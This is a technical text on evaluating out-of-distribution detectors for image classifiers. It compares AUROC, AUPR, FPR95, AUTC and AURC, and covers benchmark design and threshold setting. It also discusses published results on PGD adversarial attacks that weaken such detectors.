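Exposure beats RankOOD only on tests whose outliers come from TinyImageNet. A CIFAR-100 classifier that misses 0.2% of TinyImageNet's pictures but 61.3% of CIFAR-10's has probably learned to recognise something specific to TinyImageNet or to similar training outliers. Without the two TinyImageNet tests, exposure would lose its lead. It would average 50.1% over the three ID datasets, worse than RankOOD's 47.1% but still better than the MSP's 55.6%.

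On far-OOD images, outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 34.0%, worse than three methods that train without outliers. The best of these was LogitNorm, which keeps the overall size of the logits fixed during training to prevent overconfidence. Its average FPR95 was 31.2%. With ImageNet-200 as ID, outlier exposure had a far-OOD AUROC of 89.0%, slightly worse than an ordinary classifier with the MSP, which had 90.1%.

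## Comparing detectors and choosing a threshold

AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 summarise the same scores in different ways, so one detector can have the best AUROC while another has the best AUPR. Choosing between the detectors requires knowing how many false alarms the user can handle, how common outliers are and how much harm a missed outlier would do. None of the three metrics contains all of this information.

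### Two detectors whose ROC curves cross

Detector A is the five-level example used earlier to compute the metrics, and detector B scores the same 100 outliers and 1,000 ID inputs differently. The table shows what each detector flags as the threshold falls.

| Lowest level flagged | A, outliers caught | A, false alarms | B, outliers caught | B, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 1% | 40% | 1% |
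| 4 | 85% | 5% | 75% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Detector A is better at strict thresholds and detector B at loose ones. Their ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 8%, and each detector scores better on half of the metrics.

| Metric | A | B | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 95.55% | 96.25% | B |
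| AUPR-Out | 71.1% | 64.0% | A |
| FPR95, OOD-positive form | 20% | 10% | B |
| FPR95, ID-positive form | 15% | 25% | A |

Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, recalls a 2006 result by Davis and Goadrich that AUROC and AUPR can rank two detectors in different orders only if the detectors' ROC curves cross.

AUROC gives every false positive rate the same weight, including rates that no user would accept. Thresholds at which A flags more than 20% of normal inputs contribute about 0.79 to its area of 0.9555. Few hospitals could reread that many ordinary scans. If only thresholds that flag at most 20% of normal inputs counted, A would have the slightly larger area, 0.167 to 0.164.

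FPR95 has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a single point of the curve. Detector B raises half as many false alarms as A when both catch 95% of outliers. When both catch 85%, A has a false-alarm rate of 5% and B about 7.5%, so A is better.

AUPR depends on the ratio of outliers to ID inputs, so changing that ratio can change which detector ranks higher. With one outlier per hundred ID inputs, A leads B by 26.7% to 17.9%. With equal numbers, A leads by only 94.0% to 93.8%, and with two outliers per ID input, B leads by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

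### The dispute over AUPR

The usual argument for AUPR is that AUROC looks too good when outliers are rare. Detector A has an AUROC above 95%, but about two thirds of its alarms at λ = 3 are false, and more than 95% would be false with one outlier per hundred ID inputs. AUPR reflects these false alarms because it is based on precision. It also gives more weight to the inputs with the highest scores, which matter most to a hospital that can follow up only a few alarms.

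McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPR. They prove that, with OOD as the positive class,

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPR = 1 − π × mean of FPR(t) / F(t)

Both means are taken over thresholds t set at the outliers' scores. F(t) is the share of all inputs that the detector flags at t, and π is again the share of inputs that are ID. Dividing by F(t) makes false alarms count more at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few inputs.

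Suppose a test has two outliers and eight normal inputs, and a detector ranks the outliers second and eighth. AUROC is 56.25% and AUPR is 37.5%. Swapping either outlier with the normal input just above it corrects the order of one of the 16 outlier-normal pairs, so AUROC rises to 62.5%. But AUPR rises to 62.5% if the higher-ranked outlier moves up, and only to 39.3% if the lower-ranked one does.

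McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet which mistakes matter more, and also when misses are more serious than false alarms, as in cancer screening. A screening programme sets a low threshold, so the ranking among the highest-scoring patients hardly affects which patients it misses. They recommend AUPR when false alarms are expensive, as when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising molecules.

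They also warn that AUPR can favour groups with more positives. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, repeatedly choosing the model with the best AUPR improved the first group's AUROC and, under the more realistic of two procedures, lowered the second's. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar rates of positives and grew as the difference in rates increased. A hospital network could have the same problem if one site's scanner produced far more outliers than another's.

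McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call AUPR the better metric for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim, and 135 cite only papers that do not make it.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the usual view. Its guidance for medical image analysis, which a consortium of 73 experts agreed on through repeated surveys, recommends AUROC by default but says that average precision can be more suitable under high class imbalance. (The paper prints "balance" here, presumably by mistake.) Both positions make AUROC the default and advise reporting more than one metric, so they disagree mainly about whether imbalance is itself a reason to switch.

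Sampling error also affects the choice between AUROC and AUPR. Beam simulated tests with 10,000 cases to find which metric better distinguishes models of similar quality. AUROC was usually better, by around 10%, and by about 30% when the models were poor and positives very rare. AUPR was better only when the models had an AUROC of about 95% and at most 20% of cases were positive. Many far-OOD tests of good detectors fall in that range, but near-OOD tests on ImageNet, with AUROCs below 80%, do not. The simulation is only a rough guide because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve and improve by shifting as a whole.

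The share of outliers in a benchmark seldom matches the share in use, so a user who cares about false alarms can learn more from the precision at the expected share than from the benchmark's AUPR.

If the user can also estimate how serious each kind of error is, they can compare the detectors by expected cost, a metric in the *Metrics Reloaded* collection that weights errors by severity. With ten normal inputs per outlier, A at its best threshold has a lower expected cost than B if a missed outlier is less serious than five false alarms, and B's is lower if it is more serious. With one outlier in a thousand inputs, the break-even point is about 500 false alarms.

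### AUTC and the scale of the scores

AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 don't measure the distance between scores. Suppose one detector gives every ID image a score of 0.1 and every outlier 0.9, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Both detectors are perfect by all three metrics. But if a new camera raised every ID score by 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 would still work for the first detector, while the second would flag every image.

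Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore propose the area under the threshold curve, AUTC. For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false positive rate and the miss rate (the share of outliers accepted) against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves. The first area equals the mean ID score and the second equals one minus the mean OOD score, so

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score) / 2

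A lower AUTC is better. It is 0 when all ID inputs score 0 and all outliers score 1, and 0.5 when the two groups have the same mean score. The two perfect detectors above have AUTCs of 0.10 and 0.49. The metric penalises ID and outlier scores that lie close together, even if a threshold separates them without error.

AUTC changes when the scores are rescaled. If the five levels of detector A become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its AUTC is 17.1%. Squaring these scores lowers it to 16.0%, and taking their square roots raises it to 19.7%. A competitor with an AUTC of 18% would beat the square-root version and lose to the squared one, although both rank the inputs identically and so have the same AUROC, AUPR and FPR95. A steeper rescaling, which moves levels 1 to 3 almost to 0 and levels 4 and 5 almost to 1, lowers AUTC to about 10%, the average of A's 15% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate at λ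 = 4. Dividing all the scores by 100 raises it to 49.7%, close to the value for a useless detector.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and it appears in their own results. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network whose last layer estimates uncertainty with an approximate Gaussian process, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data. On TinyImageNet, ODIN had the higher AUROC (99.1% to 97.4%) and missed fewer outliers when both detectors flagged 5% of ID images (4.3% to 14.1%). Yet ODIN had the worse AUTC (33.6% to 26.4%) because the area under its false positive curve was larger. That area equals the average ID score, which was 0.45 for ODIN and 0.03 for SNGP on the scale used.

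Energy and distance scores are not naturally bounded between 0 and 1, so computing AUTC requires choosing how to rescale them. The metric can compare versions of one detector on a fixed scale, but a comparison between different scores partly reflects the choice of scale. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also leave open whether wider separation makes a detector more reliable on new outliers. The two curves are still a convenient way to see what happens when the threshold moves.

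### Building a fair test

Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of outlier datasets, which makes results hard to compare across papers. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, since a single average could hide a failure on the harder near-OOD group. Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of small web images, so a detector gains little from recognising a different photographic style.

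Outlier sets should not contain ID objects. Suppose 10% of the images in an outlier set show ID classes and look like ordinary ID images. A detector that perfectly separates the real outliers from ID images will then have an AUROC of only 95%, because a mislabelled image gets a higher outlier score than an ID image only half the time. To catch 95% of the outlier set, the detector must flag half of the mislabelled images, which means also flagging about half of the ID images. Its FPR95 is therefore 50% in the OOD-positive form, but 9.5% in the ID-positive form.

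Such overlap is hard to avoid with ImageNet's thousand classes. Because earlier test sets contained errors of this kind, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that they checked by hand. OpenOOD uses NINCO as one of two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. The way images are selected can also bias a test. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 using the MSP as its score wrongly classified as in-distribution, which puts the MSP at a disadvantage against any other detector.

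The outliers used to tune a detector should be different from those used to test it. For example, OpenOOD tunes CIFAR detectors on 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test outliers. It applies the same rule to outliers used for training. In the benchmark's first version, the training and test outliers shared classes, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

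Separate tuning outliers do not make the choice harmless. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned the same detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD and found that the ranking of the detectors could change. Their alternative uses only the classifier's own training data:

1. Hold out a few random classes and train a network on the rest.
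2. Treat the held-out classes as outliers and measure how well each setting of the detector separates them from the remaining classes.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and keep the setting with the best average result.
4. Apply that setting to the original classifier, which knows all the classes.

For CIFAR-10 they held out one to five classes, choosing the classes at random ten times for each number. They compared the method with two simpler substitutes for real outliers, random noise images and ID images with adversarial perturbations. The choice of tuning data mattered little for detectors with a single setting. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of about 89.6% with all three kinds of tuning data. VRA, which reshapes the network's features and has three settings, had an AUROC of 71.8% after tuning on noise, 85.7% after tuning on perturbed images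 and 86.2% after tuning on held-out classes.

Mondal and colleagues describe their results as generally comparable to tuning on OpenOOD's own outliers. That is fair for ReAct, ASH and nearest neighbours, whose averages mostly changed by a point or less and sometimes improved, but generous for the detectors with more settings. On ImageNet's far-OOD sets, VRA fell from 94.9% to 91.9%, and PLF, a similar detector with seven settings, fell from 95.3% to 91.9%. The method also requires training many extra networks, which took about half an hour each in these experiments but would take a lot of compute for large models.

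A fair comparison also needs several training runs. OpenOOD trains each classifier three times, except on the full ImageNet. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points for nearest neighbours and 1.9 for ODIN. For OpenGAN, which trains a second network to recognise outliers, the standard deviation was 15.5 points on the far-OOD sets, so a single run could have made it look useful or worse than guessing.

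Finally, the ID test images should include some whose appearance has changed. OpenOOD adds blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, artistic renderings, and newly collected images of ImageNet classes, and counts them all as ID. This lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors by more than ten points. The smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%, was for MOS, a method that first sorts classes into broader groups. The MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. Many detectors were therefore reacting to unfamiliar appearance as well as unfamiliar objects.

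### Setting a threshold from ID data

A user who has chosen a detector must still set λ, usually with plenty of ID inputs but no representative outliers. The usual procedure needs only ID inputs. The user scores ID inputs that the classifier did not train on, chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and sets λ so that this fraction of the scores lies at or above it. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a limit of 5%, λ lies just above the 51st-highest score. Using training inputs instead would make the threshold too low, because the classifier is usually more confident on them.

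If future ID inputs come from the same distribution, about 5% will raise false alarms. With 1,000 inputs, the true rate could be roughly between 3.7% and 6.4% because of sampling error. A new scanner or a change of season can raise the false alarm rate much further.

The miss rate, the probability that an outlier scores below λ, cannot be estimated from ID data alone because it depends on the outliers' distribution. The next table shows this problem in the experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. They set each detector's threshold once from CIFAR-10 alone, at 5% false alarms, and once with CIFAR-100 as example outliers, at the point where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. The first three rows give the share of outliers missed.

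| Measured on | ODIN, λ from CIFAR-10 alone | ODIN, λ with CIFAR-100 | SNGP, λ from CIFAR-10 alone | SNGP, λ with CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, missed | 4.3% | 0.5% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| LSUN, missed | 11.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SVHN, missed | 50.9% | 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, false alarms | 5.0% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 16.2% |

With the same threshold, ODIN missed about one in 23 TinyImageNet pictures but half of the house numbers. A user who had tested it only on TinyImageNet would have greatly overestimated its protection. Using CIFAR-100 to set the threshold reduced the misses on all three sets but caused three to four times as many false alarms. CIFAR-100 leads to a cautious threshold because it closely resembles CIFAR-10, but some other kind of outlier could still score lower than any of these, and the miss rate on it could be as high as 100%.

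### False alarms when outliers are rare

Suppose a hospital system uses detector A with a threshold of λ = 3 to screen 100,000 scans, of which 100 are outliers. The detector catches 95% of the outliers and flags 20% of the normal scans. That gives 95 true alarms and 0.20 × 99,900 = 19,980 false ones, so about 0.5% of alarms are real. A doctor who needs two minutes to review each flagged scan would spend about 670 hours finding those 95 outliers.

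The detector is still informative, because only five of the 79,925 scans it accepts are outliers. That is about one in 16,000, compared with one in 1,000 among all scans.

A stricter threshold still leaves most alarms false. At λ = 5, detector A catches 60 outliers and raises 999 false alarms, so about 6% of alarms are real. To catch 95 outliers with half of its alarms real, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Benchmark results seldom include rates that low, and a test with 1,000 ID inputs could hardly measure them, since it would produce only one false alarm on average.

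The 20% is a less certain estimate than it looks. When OOD is the positive class, FPR95 has sampling error from both the outliers that determine the threshold and the ID inputs used to measure the false positive rate at that threshold. With 100 outliers, a threshold that catches 95% of the sample will catch about 95% of all such outliers, with a standard error of 2.2 points. On detector A's ROC curve, catching 92.8% of outliers corresponds to a false positive rate of 17%, and catching 97.2% corresponds to 36%. Within one standard error, the number of false alarms therefore ranges from about 17,000 to 36,000. The 1,000 ID inputs add a standard error of only 1.3 points to the false positive rate.

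The error is lopsided because the ROC curve flattens near the top, where catching slightly more outliers causes many more false alarms. With 10,000 outliers, the same calculation gives a range of 19.7% to 21.6%. AUROC is less sensitive. Beam simulated a model with an AUROC of 95%, and tests with 100 positives among 10,000 cases gave values between 92.9% and 96.7% in 95% of samples. The ID-positive form of FPR95 takes its threshold from the ID inputs, so it avoids most of the problem, although detector A's 15% still has a standard error of at least 3.6 points with 100 outliers. A simple way to estimate the whole error, apart from variation between training runs, is to resample both groups of test inputs many times and recompute the metric each time.

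### Counting all of the classifier's failures

If the hospital's classifier is 95% accurate on the 99,900 normal scans, it mislabels about 5,000 of them, fifty times the number of outliers. An OOD benchmark counts flagging any of those 5,000 as a mistake, although a doctor would want to see them.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most papers on OOD detection say their purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, but test whether a score recognises inputs from another dataset. If the purpose is to prevent wrong answers, they argue, the test should count them from every source, including ordinary mistakes, corrupted images and new classes.

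One proposed metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a detector ranks four images from most to least normal, and the classifier mislabels only the third. As the detector accepts each image in turn, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which averages 14.6%. If the mislabelled image came last, AURC would be 6.25%, and if the classifier made no mistakes, it would be 0. A method can therefore improve AURC by ranking inputs better or by making the classifier more accurate.

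The second route matters for methods that change the classifier. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate confidence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it ranked the classifier's errors better than a baseline that averages the softmax over 50 passes with random parts of the network switched off. But the baseline also made the classifier more accurate, and it achieved a better AURC.

The table gives AURC in percent for three scores on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. In the second row, the classifier learned broader groups of classes, and the test used classes from those groups that it had never seen. In the last two rows, Jaeger and colleagues left out misclassified ID images, so the results reflect only the new classes.

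| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID images | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Unseen members of known groups | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| SVHN as new classes | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |

Scores designed for OOD detection did slightly better on CIFAR-10's new classes and worse on every kind of familiar class. Across six ID datasets, none of the published methods in the study beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of failures. The study predates several of the post-hoc scores described earlier and did not include energy, ReAct or nearest neighbours, so its results do not cover them.

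The MSP sometimes looks worse than it is because, at the usual 32-bit precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and tie. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the MSP's AUROC for detecting misclassifications from 85.9% to 94.9%. Without this switch, a new score's apparent improvement over the MSP may come from rounding.

Like AUROC, AURC averages over operating points that nobody would choose, such as accepting only a tenth of all inputs. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that some applications call for a narrower range. AURC also depends on the mix of failures in the test data, and it suits users who want to avoid wrong labels but not a team looking for new diseases.

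The two approaches conflict most clearly over familiar objects with a changed appearance. In OpenOOD's extended test, the ImageNet classifier correctly labelled 54% of the combined ID images, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones. If it mistakes a blurred dog for a cat, Zhang and colleagues count flagging the picture as a false alarm, while Jaeger and colleagues count it as a success because it prevents a wrong label.

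## Attacking a detector and measuring the damage

An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the anomaly score, then change the image to raise or lower that score. This is a white-box attack, and most published tests use it because it gives the attacker the most information. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 in such attacks has reduced some detectors' AUROC from above 97% on unaltered images to below 1%.

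### Projected gradient descent on the score

The standard method of attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. With anomaly score S, budget ε and step size α, it works as follows:

1. Add a random change of at most ε to every pixel value of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓS, whose sign at each pixel value shows whether a small increase there would raise or lower the score.
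3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that helps the attacker. For an ID image this is the direction that raises S, to cause a false alarm. For an OOD image it is the direction that lowers S, so that the detector misses the outlier.
4. If a pixel value now differs from the original by more than ε, or lies outside the range of valid values, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
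5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, each repetition computes

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t ± α sign(∇ₓS(x_t)))

where the sign is plus for an ID image and minus for an OOD image.

Suppose two pixel values are 120 and 60 on a 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 3. The first value can range from 112 to 128 and the second from 52 to 68. The random start gives 125 and 58, and raising the score requires a lower first value and a higher second one. The first three steps give (122, 61), (119, 64) and (116, 67). The fourth gives (113, 70), and the projection reduces the 70 to 68. The fifth would take the first value to 110, so the projection returns it to 112. Both values are now at the edge of the budget and stay there unless the gradient changes sign. The sign often changes in a real network because the effect of one pixel depends on the others,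 so the attack has to recompute the gradient at every step.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size ε instead. It is quick, but it uses only the gradient at the original image.

The step size has to suit the number of steps. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) set it to 2.5 ε/N, where ε is the perturbation budget and N is the number of steps. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, each step is 2/255. The steps add up to 2.5 times the budget, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

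Attackers sometimes replace the score S with a related quantity that has a more useful gradient. For detectors based on softmax probabilities, Chen and colleagues make an ID image look anomalous by lowering the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the image's softmax probabilities, which outlier exposure also lowers on its training outliers. They make an outlier look normal by lowering the entropy of its probabilities, which concentrates them on one class. The substitution matters most for images that the network classifies very confidently. If a ten-class network has an MSP of 99.999% on an image, the MSP's derivative with respect to the top logit is about 0.00001, while the cross-entropy's is about 0.9. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient still works unless rounding errors corrupt it.

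PGD searches for a harmful change to the input but may miss the worst one, so Chen and colleagues describe the error rate under their attack as a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. A low robust AUROC therefore proves that a detector is vulnerable, but a detector may score well only because the attack was weak.

### Three kinds of attack test

Papers that report robustness to attack may have run quite different tests, and their results are not interchangeable.

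A classifier-only attack alters an ID image until the classifier mislabels it, without using the detector. Researchers then run the detector on the altered image, but they disagree about what it should do. Chen and colleagues think the detector should accept the image, because a slightly altered dog is still a dog. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and found that nine detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of images altered by up to 1/255, which they consider a good result. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, want the detector to flag such images because the classifier's label is wrong, so they would consider the same rates a failure.

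An end-to-end attack applies PGD to the detector's own score. The gradient has to pass through every step the detector applies to the image, including any preprocessing. The attacker may target only ID images or only OOD images.

An attack on both sides is an end-to-end attack on ID and OOD images in the same test.

### The five-level example under attack

The five-level detector assigns scores from 1 to 5 to 100 outliers and 1,000 ID inputs. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower any input's score by one level. Outliers at level 1 cannot fall further, and ID inputs at level 5 cannot rise further.

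If the attacker lowers every outlier, 60 outliers end up at level 4, 25 at level 3, 10 at level 2 and 5 at level 1. Each outlier at level 4 scores above 950 ID inputs and ties with 40, so it earns 970 points, down from 995 at level 5. The total for all outliers falls from 95,550 points to 87,825 out of 100,000. To catch 95 outliers, the detector now has to flag everything at level 2 and above, including half of the ID inputs.

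| Inputs attacked | AUROC | AUPR-Out | FPR95, OOD-positive form | FPR95, ID-positive form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55% | 71.1% | 20% | 15% |
| OOD only | 87.8% | 42.2% | 50% | 40% |
| ID only | 87.9% | 42.2% | 50% | 40% |
| Both | 71.3% | 18.8% | 100% | 100% |

Both forms of FPR95 are 100%, the worst possible value, even though an AUROC of 71.3% makes the detector look somewhat useful. After the attack on both sides, no ID input remains at level 1 and no outlier remains at level 5. Any threshold that catches 95 outliers therefore flags every ID input, and any threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts every outlier.

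Moving each group by one level lowers AUROC about as much as moving only the outliers by two levels, which gives an AUROC of 72.5%. Attacking both groups therefore effectively doubles the budget, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues note. If the attacker can move both groups by two levels, AUROC falls to 15%. Most attacked outliers then look more normal than most attacked ID inputs, and the detector does far worse than random scoring. Reversing the sign of the score would not fix this, because the attacker could reverse the attack too.

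These FPR95 values use a threshold that changes with the attack, but a hospital or carmaker fixes its threshold in advance. With the threshold λ fixed at 3, the one-level attack on both sides reduces the share of outliers caught from 95% to 85% and raises false alarms from 20% to 50%. That damage is serious, but less extreme than an FPR95 of 100%. These two rates are more informative than a robust AUROC for someone who has already chosen a threshold.

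### Damage to undefended detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured how much adversarial attacks degrade existing detectors. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and averaged the results over eight outlier datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs of birds and flowers. Each attack ran for ten steps with a budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROC in percent for detectors without a defence. The first three use a vision transformer. OpenGAN, whose second network learns from real and generated outliers, can work on features or directly on pixels.

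| Detector | Unaltered | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| OpenGAN, features | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| OpenGAN, pixels | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Every result under attack is below the 50% expected from random guessing, even when the attacker alters only the ID images or only the outliers. When both are attacked, the MSP ranks the outlier as more anomalous than the ID image in only two of every thousand pairs. OpenGAN's 26.6% may be too high because Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed its developers' testing instructions, which let images in a batch influence one another's scores. They describe this as an information leak.

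The MSP does worst when the attacker alters outliers, and the Mahalanobis distance does worst when the attacker alters ID images. A test that alters only one kind of image would therefore rank the two detectors in opposite orders depending on which kind it alters. The Mahalanobis distance probably does worse on altered ID images because almost any change to an image's features moves them further from their class mean, whereas making an outlier look normal requires moving its features towards one particular mean.

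A budget of 8/255 is at the high end, and some researchers consider it unrealistic. In a May 2026 test, Stoica and colleagues used smaller budgets and ran 40 steps of PGD on five undefended post-hoc scores. They used the CIFAR-10 classifiers and the six outlier datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark, on which the MSP averages about 90% without an attack. Their scores are higher for ID inputs, so their PGD-max attack, which raises the score, makes outliers look normal. The table gives AUROC in percent. The last score, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

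| Score | OOD attacked, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | ID attacked, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 68.4 | 48.7 | 27.9 |
| Energy | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 | 72.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 |
| GEN | 56.9 | 24.1 | 3.5 | 72.0 | 52.4 | 26.0 |
| ODIN | 52.6 | 25.9 | 5.6 | 69.1 | 50.4 | 24.8 |
| fDBD | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 | 76.2 | 58.9 | 35.5 |

At 2/255, the MSP is still slightly better than guessing on attacked outliers. At 4/255, an attacked outlier scores as more normal than an unaltered ID image in three pairs out of four. The first four scores all depend on the classifier's outputs and fall at nearly the same rate, so the small advantages that separate them on clean benchmarks hardly matter under attack. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, smaller perturbations do as much damage. The MSP, energy and GEN are all below 50% at 2/255, whether the attacker alters the ID images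 or the outliers.

PRO and ODIN, which change the image before scoring it, have some accidental protection, but mainly against attacks in one direction. Adding PRO to GEN raises AUROC at 8/255 from 26.0% to 56.0% when the attacker alters ID images, but only from 3.5% to 10.5% when the attacker alters outliers. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, ODIN does slightly better on attacked outliers (31.4%) than on attacked ID images (27.8%). The paper's tables give these two values correctly, but its text swaps them. The attack used gradients of the underlying score, which suggests it ignored the extra step in PRO and ODIN. An attacker who included that step might remove some of the protection.

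Changing pixel values by 1/255, the smallest possible step in an 8-bit image, can be enough to make a detector fail. Chen and colleagues attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs with this budget and ten steps of PGD. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the MSP's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 10.3%, ODIN's from 93.9% to 28.5%, and that of a Mahalanobis detector from 88.5% to 32.5%. Outlier exposure did not help much. Its AUROC fell from 98.5% to 25.1%, and its FPR95 in the ID-positive form rose from 4.5% to 99.99%. Training on unaltered outliers had lowered the network's confidence on them, but not on slightly altered versions of them.

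The 10.3% is much lower than anything Stoica and colleagues found at 2/255, although a budget of 1/255 on each side allows about the same total movement as 2/255 on one side. The two tests used different networks and outliers. Chen and colleagues also attacked the entropy and cross-entropy, which may have given the attack better gradients than the MSP itself. The comparison shows that it is hard to assign a single robust AUROC to a score such as the MSP.

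The detectors were less vulnerable on traffic signs. With a German set of sign photographs as ID data, an attack at 1/255 lowered the MSP's AUROC only from 98.5% to 73.3%. But its FPR95 rose from 1.1% to 97.6%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of signs would also accept almost all the altered outliers. Outlier exposure held up better on this dataset, with an AUROC of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 25.9% under attack. In a driving system, where an attacker might want a mailbox to pass as a stop sign, the detector would still miss about one altered outlier in four.

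### Near-OOD images, CLIP and image size

Large pretrained models have greatly improved near-OOD detection. In 2022, *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* tested whether better features also resist attack, using a large vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. On unaltered images, the model's best single score had an AUROC of 98.0%, above the human benchmark of about 96%. The attack altered 128 outliers and no ID images.

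An ID image of a crab has a Mahalanobis score of about 1,000, which is typical of the training classes. A change to the image too small to notice raised its score to about 2,800, which is typical of outliers. A similar change to an image of an airplane lowered its score from about 2,800 to 600, which made it look more normal than the typical ID image.

The table gives AUROC in percent at a budget of 1/255, with only the outliers attacked.

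| Detector | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.3 | 27.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 41.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1 | 71.8 |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7 | Below 10 |

CLIP did worst, even though, unlike the other detectors, it was given the names of the outlier classes as well as the ID classes. It compared the image with both lists, took the best match in each and used the difference as its score. An attacker therefore only has to make an image of an airplane resemble the description of any one of the hundred ID classes a little more than it resembles "airplane".

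These figures may understate the damage. The attack took 30 small steps without a projection, and the paper estimated each image's score at the point where its changes reached 1/255. An attack designed for that budget could have used it more fully.

Relative Mahalanobis distance kept much more of its AUROC than the plain distance, but this advantage was far smaller in other tests. With house numbers from SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC of plain distance fell from 99.4% to 34.5% and that of relative distance from 97.2% to 43.2%. Both ended up lower than on CIFAR-10, even though SVHN is far-OOD and easier to detect without an attack. A score that withstands a budget of 1/255 fairly well can still fail at a larger one. At 8/255, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and only the outliers attacked, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found AUROCs of 27.9% for plain distance and 36.1% for relative distance.

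Averaging the scores of two networks also helped at 1/255. On images of slightly lower resolution, plain distance had AUROCs under attack of 56.1% and 54.9% with the individual networks and 68.7% with the averaged score. With relative distance, the averaged score reached 78.6%. The attacker targeted the averaged score in these tests, so the gain doesn't depend on keeping the second network secret.

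The size of the image the attacker controls had a larger effect than either change. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, but this transformer requires 384 by 384, so the software enlarges them first. An attacker can alter about 442,000 values in the enlarged copy, compared with about 3,000 in the original. When the attack could alter only the original, plain distance kept an AUROC of 93.1% instead of falling to 41.3%. That result comes from only 32 attacked images, but the gap is too large to attribute to the sample. The budget per pixel was the same in both cases, so reports of robustness need to include the resolution as well. An attacker who uploads small pictures to a website can alter only the originals, while one who has broken into the system behind it may be able to alter the enlarged copies.

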